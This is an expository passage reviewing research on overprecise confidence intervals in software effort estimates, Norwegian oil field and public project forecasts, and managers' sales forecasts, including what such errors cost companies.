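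Forecasters in a three-year geopolitical tournament were much better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 3 percentage points across 494,552 forecasts, and by 1 point among those who had been trained and worked in teams. They gave probabilities for events instead of ranges for quantities, and the researchers had designed the questions and the training to make the forecasters accurate.

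## Managers' estimates of their own sales and projects

Managers know far more about their own projects than a finance chief can know about next year's stock market, and they can influence the result. If a software project is running late, its manager can drop a feature. But managers may have a reason to give narrow ranges, since sounding sure can help them win a contract or a budget.

### Software estimates with immediate feedback

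Magne Jørgensen and Karl Halvor Teigen asked 12 software professionals to estimate the working hours for 30 maintenance tasks that a telecommunications company had already completed. The participants gave a 90% interval for each task and learned the actual figure before estimating the next. Jørgensen and Moløkken report in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* that 64% of the intervals contained the actual figure for the first ten tasks, 70% for the next ten and 81% for the last ten. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals were a little over half as wide as a 90% hit rate required for the first ten tasks, and about four fifths as wide for the last ten.

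The software professionals learned much more than the CFOs did, but the CFOs had to wait a year for each outcome. The software professionals also needed a lot of practice. Before the 30 tasks, they had estimated ten other projects with feedback and had a hit rate of 58%, so they saw about 30 outcomes before their hit rate came close to 90%.

All 12 people estimated the same tasks, so each hit rate depends on only ten separate outcomes, and the last ten tasks may simply have been easier.

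### Why software ranges stay narrow

Software companies rarely give their staff this kind of feedback. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken examined more than 100 projects at six organisations. About 30% of the projects had minimum and maximum estimates for each activity, but only three had recorded the actual hours in a form that could be compared with these estimates.

In those three projects, the actual hours were supposed to be very unlikely to fall outside the estimated ranges, but the ranges contained them only 33%, 44% and 21% of the time. In one project, the ranges would have had to be more than eight times as wide to contain 90% of the outcomes. The estimates of total hours were off by only 6% to 15%, because activities that took longer than expected offset others that took less time, so a company that looked only at the totals would not notice how poor the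 ranges were.

Jørgensen and colleagues asked 20 professionals to give a 90% interval for the total hours of a project that their company had completed in about 2,400 hours. Only two of the intervals contained that figure, and all 20 central estimates were too low. Both of those intervals came from managers who dealt with customers and contracts, not from developers or project managers. The researchers suggest that technical staff divided the project into parts and forgot some of them, while the others compared the whole project with earlier ones. Because the study used only one project, an unusual outcome could have made nearly everyone miss, though the project's leader reported no exceptional problems.

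The same 20 people then discussed the project in teams of four, and two of the five team ranges contained the outcome. In *Combination of Software Development Effort Prediction Intervals*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found that if the members' ranges had been averaged instead, none of the team ranges would have contained it, since an average keeps any error that the members share. Discussion helped by raising the central estimates, but it did not widen the ranges relative to those estimates.

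People may also pay little attention to the stated probability. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students to estimate the same programming task, each with a single interval at 50%, 75%, 90% or 99%. The typical range was about 0.8 times the central estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in each of the others. If 0.8 was right for 50%, the 99% group needed a range of about 3.1 times the central estimate. Students asked for both a 50% and a 99% interval might still have given a wider range for 99%.

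Professionals also have a reason to keep their ranges narrow. One developer told the researchers that a very wide range would look like "a total lack of competence". To test whether managers think this way, the researchers showed 37 software professionals the records of two imaginary developers. Both developers gave the same central estimates for five tasks and said they were 90% sure of their ranges, but one's narrow ranges contained three of the outcomes and the other's wide ranges contained four. Thirty-five participants preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, and 29 thought this developer knew more about the work.

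That preference has some justification, since five tasks are too few to show much about calibration and a narrow range is more useful for planning. But it gives developers a good reason to understate their uncertainty. In a second comparison, the two developers gave identical ranges, which contained the outcome in three of five tasks, but one claimed to be 90% sure and the other only 60%. The professionals were almost evenly split between them, 15 to 14. A developer therefore seems to lose less favour by admitting to a lower probability than by giving a wide range.

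### Asking for a probability instead of a range

A manager can take advantage of this by choosing the range and asking the developer how likely the outcome is to fall inside it. The experiment with the 30 maintenance tasks included a second group who did this. Their range always ran from half to twice their own central estimate, and they stated the probability that it would contain the actual hours. Jørgensen, in *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, gives the results for both groups:

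| Tasks | Own 90% intervals: hit rate | Fixed range: average stated probability | Fixed range: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten practice projects | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| Tasks 1 to 10 | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| Tasks 11 to 20 | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| Tasks 21 to 30 | 81% | 71% | 73% |

The group with the fixed range was close to calibrated from the start. Its hit rate rose by only 6 points over the 30 tasks, compared with 17 points in the other group. This suggests that the other group improved mainly by widening its ranges, not just because the later tasks were easier.

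Jørgensen then tested the two methods on 70 real projects at two Norwegian companies, which assigned a method to each project at random. In 47 projects, staff gave a 90% interval for the hours, and 74% of these intervals contained the actual hours. In the other 23, staff separately judged how likely the project was to take more than half the estimated hours and how likely it was to take less than twice the estimate. The probabilities they gave averaged 88%, and the outcomes they were judging occurred 87% of the time.

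The two results are closer than they look, because a one-sided limit is easier to stay within than a range with two ends. A project can't take both less than half and more than twice its estimate, so the chances of the two misses can be added together. The answers therefore implied a 76% chance of finishing between the two limits, and about 74% of the projects did. The ranges that staff had set themselves had the same hit rate, but those staff had claimed 90%.

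Jørgensen suggests two reasons for the improvement. First, developers don't look incompetent for a wide range they didn't choose. Second, the question fits how people remember past work, since it is easier to recall that one project in ten took twice as long as planned than to turn such memories into a 90% limit.

The method made staff no better at telling risky projects from safe ones, and Jørgensen warns that its advantage might disappear for probabilities of 60% or 70%. Still, it worked better than reminding people of past errors. Jørgensen and Moløkken had 19 teams estimate the same project, but first asked nine of them to recall how far similar projects had missed their estimates. On average, these nine recalled that about a third of projects had overrun by more than 50%. Yet the maximum they were "almost sure" not to exceed averaged only 46% above their estimate, similar to the 50%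 in the other teams. The reminder mainly led them to raise their minimum, which made their ranges narrower.

### Oil production forecasts

Oil companies make much larger commitments based on such ranges. When a company decides to develop a field in Norwegian waters, it gives the authorities a forecast of each year's production, with an expected figure and an 80% interval. For *Production Forecasting*, Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues gained access to these confidential forecasts for 56 fields approved between 1995 and 2017. They could compare the ranges with actual production over the first four years for 32 of the fields.

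Only 31% of those fields produced an amount inside the 80% interval. Production was below the median forecast in 84% of them, rather than the expected half, so the forecasts were too optimistic.

Optimism alone would not produce such a low hit rate. Suppose the ranges had the correct width and were simply centred too high, by enough to put 84% of outcomes below the median. With a normal distribution, the results would be those in the third column:

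| Actual production | Calibrated forecasts | Optimistic forecasts of the correct width | The 32 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 10% | 39% | 59% |
| Inside the range | 80% | 60% | 31% |
| Above the range | 10% | 1% | 10% |

The fields whose outcomes were above the forecast range are the clearest sign of overprecision, since there would be almost none if the forecasts were merely too high. But there were only three such fields, 10% of the 32.

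The four-year ranges may also exaggerate the overprecision, because the researchers built them by adding up the variances of the yearly forecasts, which is correct only if the errors in different years are independent. A field with less oil than expected will probably produce less than forecast every year. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the correct four-year range would be about twice as wide, and much of the apparent overprecision could disappear. This problem should get worse as more years are added up, but the results changed little when the researchers used anything from two to seven years. Some of the older forecasts may also have used other probabilities, because the early guidelines did not specify any.

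None of this explains the optimism, which would look even greater if the researchers had counted late starts. The average field began production 202 days late, but the researchers shifted each forecast to start in the year production actually began.

Bratvold and colleagues suspect that some companies inflated their forecasts on purpose. Forecasts were more optimistic after periods of low oil prices, when a project needs higher production to look profitable. The evidence is weak, because the relation was strong only when the researchers compared a smoothed curve of forecast errors with the oil price three years earlier. Forecasts could also be too optimistic without any deceit, because companies are more likely to develop a field if its forecast is high, and some forecasts are high by mistake.

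The forecasts were no better at the end of the period than at the beginning, even though companies had adopted much more elaborate methods for estimating uncertainty.

### Norway's large public projects

Norway's large public projects, such as roads, railways and government buildings, have a much better record. After a wave of cost overruns in the 1990s, the government introduced outside reviews of cost estimates in 2000. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025) contains the current rules, which apply to most state projects above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects, but not to the state's direct investments in petroleum.

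Outside consultants review each project once before the government chooses a concept and again before parliament approves the money. The agency in charge normally gets a target equal to the P50 estimate, the cost that the project has a 50% chance of staying within. Parliament sets a higher budget, normally the P85 estimate minus the savings from a list of possible cuts to the project.

Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, reported that 41% of 94 projects finished below P50, the cost they were estimated to have a 50% chance of staying within. The 9-point shortfall from 50% could be chance, since the standard error with 94 projects is about 5 points. Klakegg also reported that 74% of projects finished within budget. The budget is set at P85, the cost with an estimated 85% chance of not being exceeded, or lower if there is a list of cuts. The gap between 74% and 85% is less likely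 to be chance if the number of projects was similar, but because some budgets are below P85, fewer than 85% of projects should stay within budget even if the estimates are calibrated.

The overprecision is mild even if we ignore the cuts. If costs are normally distributed, the two percentages imply that the distance from P50 to P85 was about 84% of what it should have been. The average cost was 4.4% above the target and 4.8% below the budget.

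*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021), a calibration study of 69 of these large government projects, also found that the P50 estimates were accurate on average and the intervals reasonably well calibrated. But the width of an interval gave no useful indication of which projects were riskier. The hit rate cannot reveal this problem, because the right share of projects may stay within budget even when every project gets much the same percentage as a reserve, which leaves the safe projects with too much money and the risky ones with too little.

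*Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) covers 111 projects and reports that three out of four cost less than their budget, with an average saving of 5%. But the projects finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both their cost and time targets. According to the paper, some large projects still under construction are in trouble. The record could get worse, because the projects that take longest to finish enter the figures last.

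In *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, Welde and Klakegg (2022) studied 96 projects, of which about a quarter exceeded their budget. They credited this result to outside reviews together with better estimation methods. Outside reviewers have less to gain from a low estimate than an agency that wants its project approved, and they see many projects.

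There are other possible reasons for the good results. The road authority had already begun to estimate costs as probabilities in the mid-1990s, before the reviews started. The final estimate also comes late, normally after planners have completed the preliminary design, so it already includes any earlier rise in cost. And a manager who is about to exceed the budget can make cuts, which can bring the final cost within the forecast range without making the original forecast any better.

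None of these studies compares similar projects with and without a review, so they cannot show how much the reviewers contributed. The oil forecasts do show that asking for probabilities is not enough to prevent overprecision.

### Sales forecasts

Ben-David and colleagues could not compare CFOs' ranges for their own investments with the results, but researchers can make this comparison for sales forecasts. Barrero (2019), in *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, used a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which mostly reaches finance chiefs and chief executives. Respondents give five possible figures for their company's sales growth over the next year and a probability for each. The answers are confidential, so managers have little reason to try to impress anyone with them.

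Between 2014 and 2019, the managers' answers implied that their forecasts would be off by 3.5 percentage points on average, but the actual average error was 18.3 points. Managers gave too little probability even to ordinary errors of 10 to 20 points, so a few disasters do not explain the difference. Optimism does not explain it either, because average sales growth was 5.4%, higher than the average forecast of 4.0%.

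Research on factories seems at first to contradict this. *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2020) analysed a US Census Bureau survey of about 35,000 manufacturing plants, which asked similar five-point questions. Boutros and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as finding that the answers resemble historical data. Managers of plants with more volatile past sales reported more uncertainty, and those who reported more uncertainty later made larger forecast errors. *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019) found the same link between uncertainty and errors in the Atlanta survey.

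Managers can know that their plant is riskier than others and still underestimate how risky it is. When Bloom and colleagues compared managers' forecasts with actual sales in 2017, the spread of the errors was four times what the managers' answers implied. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval that narrow would contain the outcome only about 25% of the time. Reported uncertainty also varied too little between plants. When one plant's past sales growth was twice as volatile as another's, its managers reported only about 20% more uncertainty on average.

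Mistakes in reported sales could make the forecast errors look larger than they were, though Barrero argues that such mistakes are unlikely to explain the result in the Atlanta survey. In both surveys, managers had some idea of which businesses were riskier but greatly underestimated the risk in all of them.

### What the errors cost a company

These gaps between expected and actual errors are measurements. To estimate what they cost, Barrero had to build a model of how managers hire. In the model, a company's profitability changes from one quarter to the next according to this rule:

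log(next profitability) = μ + ρ × log(current profitability) + σ × random shock

Managers follow the same rule but may use the wrong numbers. Overprecise managers underestimate σ, the size of the shocks. The survey also showed that managers overestimate how long good and bad times last, which corresponds to a ρ that is too high.

After a good quarter, such a manager hires too many people, then has to lay some off when profitability falls back. In the model, the cost of these changes rises with the square of the hiring rate, so hiring twice as fast costs four times as much. Barrero's 2019 version estimates that a typical company would be worth 2.1% more with a manager who had accurate beliefs. An earlier draft put the gain at 1.9%, and the published version, Barrero (2022), puts the loss from inaccurate beliefs at 2.1% to 6.8%.

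These figures combine the effects of both errors, so they do not show the loss from overprecision alone. They also depend on the cost of hiring and firing, and Barrero notes that earlier models without such costs found smaller losses. *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts*, which uses a survey of Italian companies, found that managers react too little to new information, whereas the managers in Barrero's study react too much. Its model implies that forecasting errors significantly distort investment but only slightly reduce companies' value.
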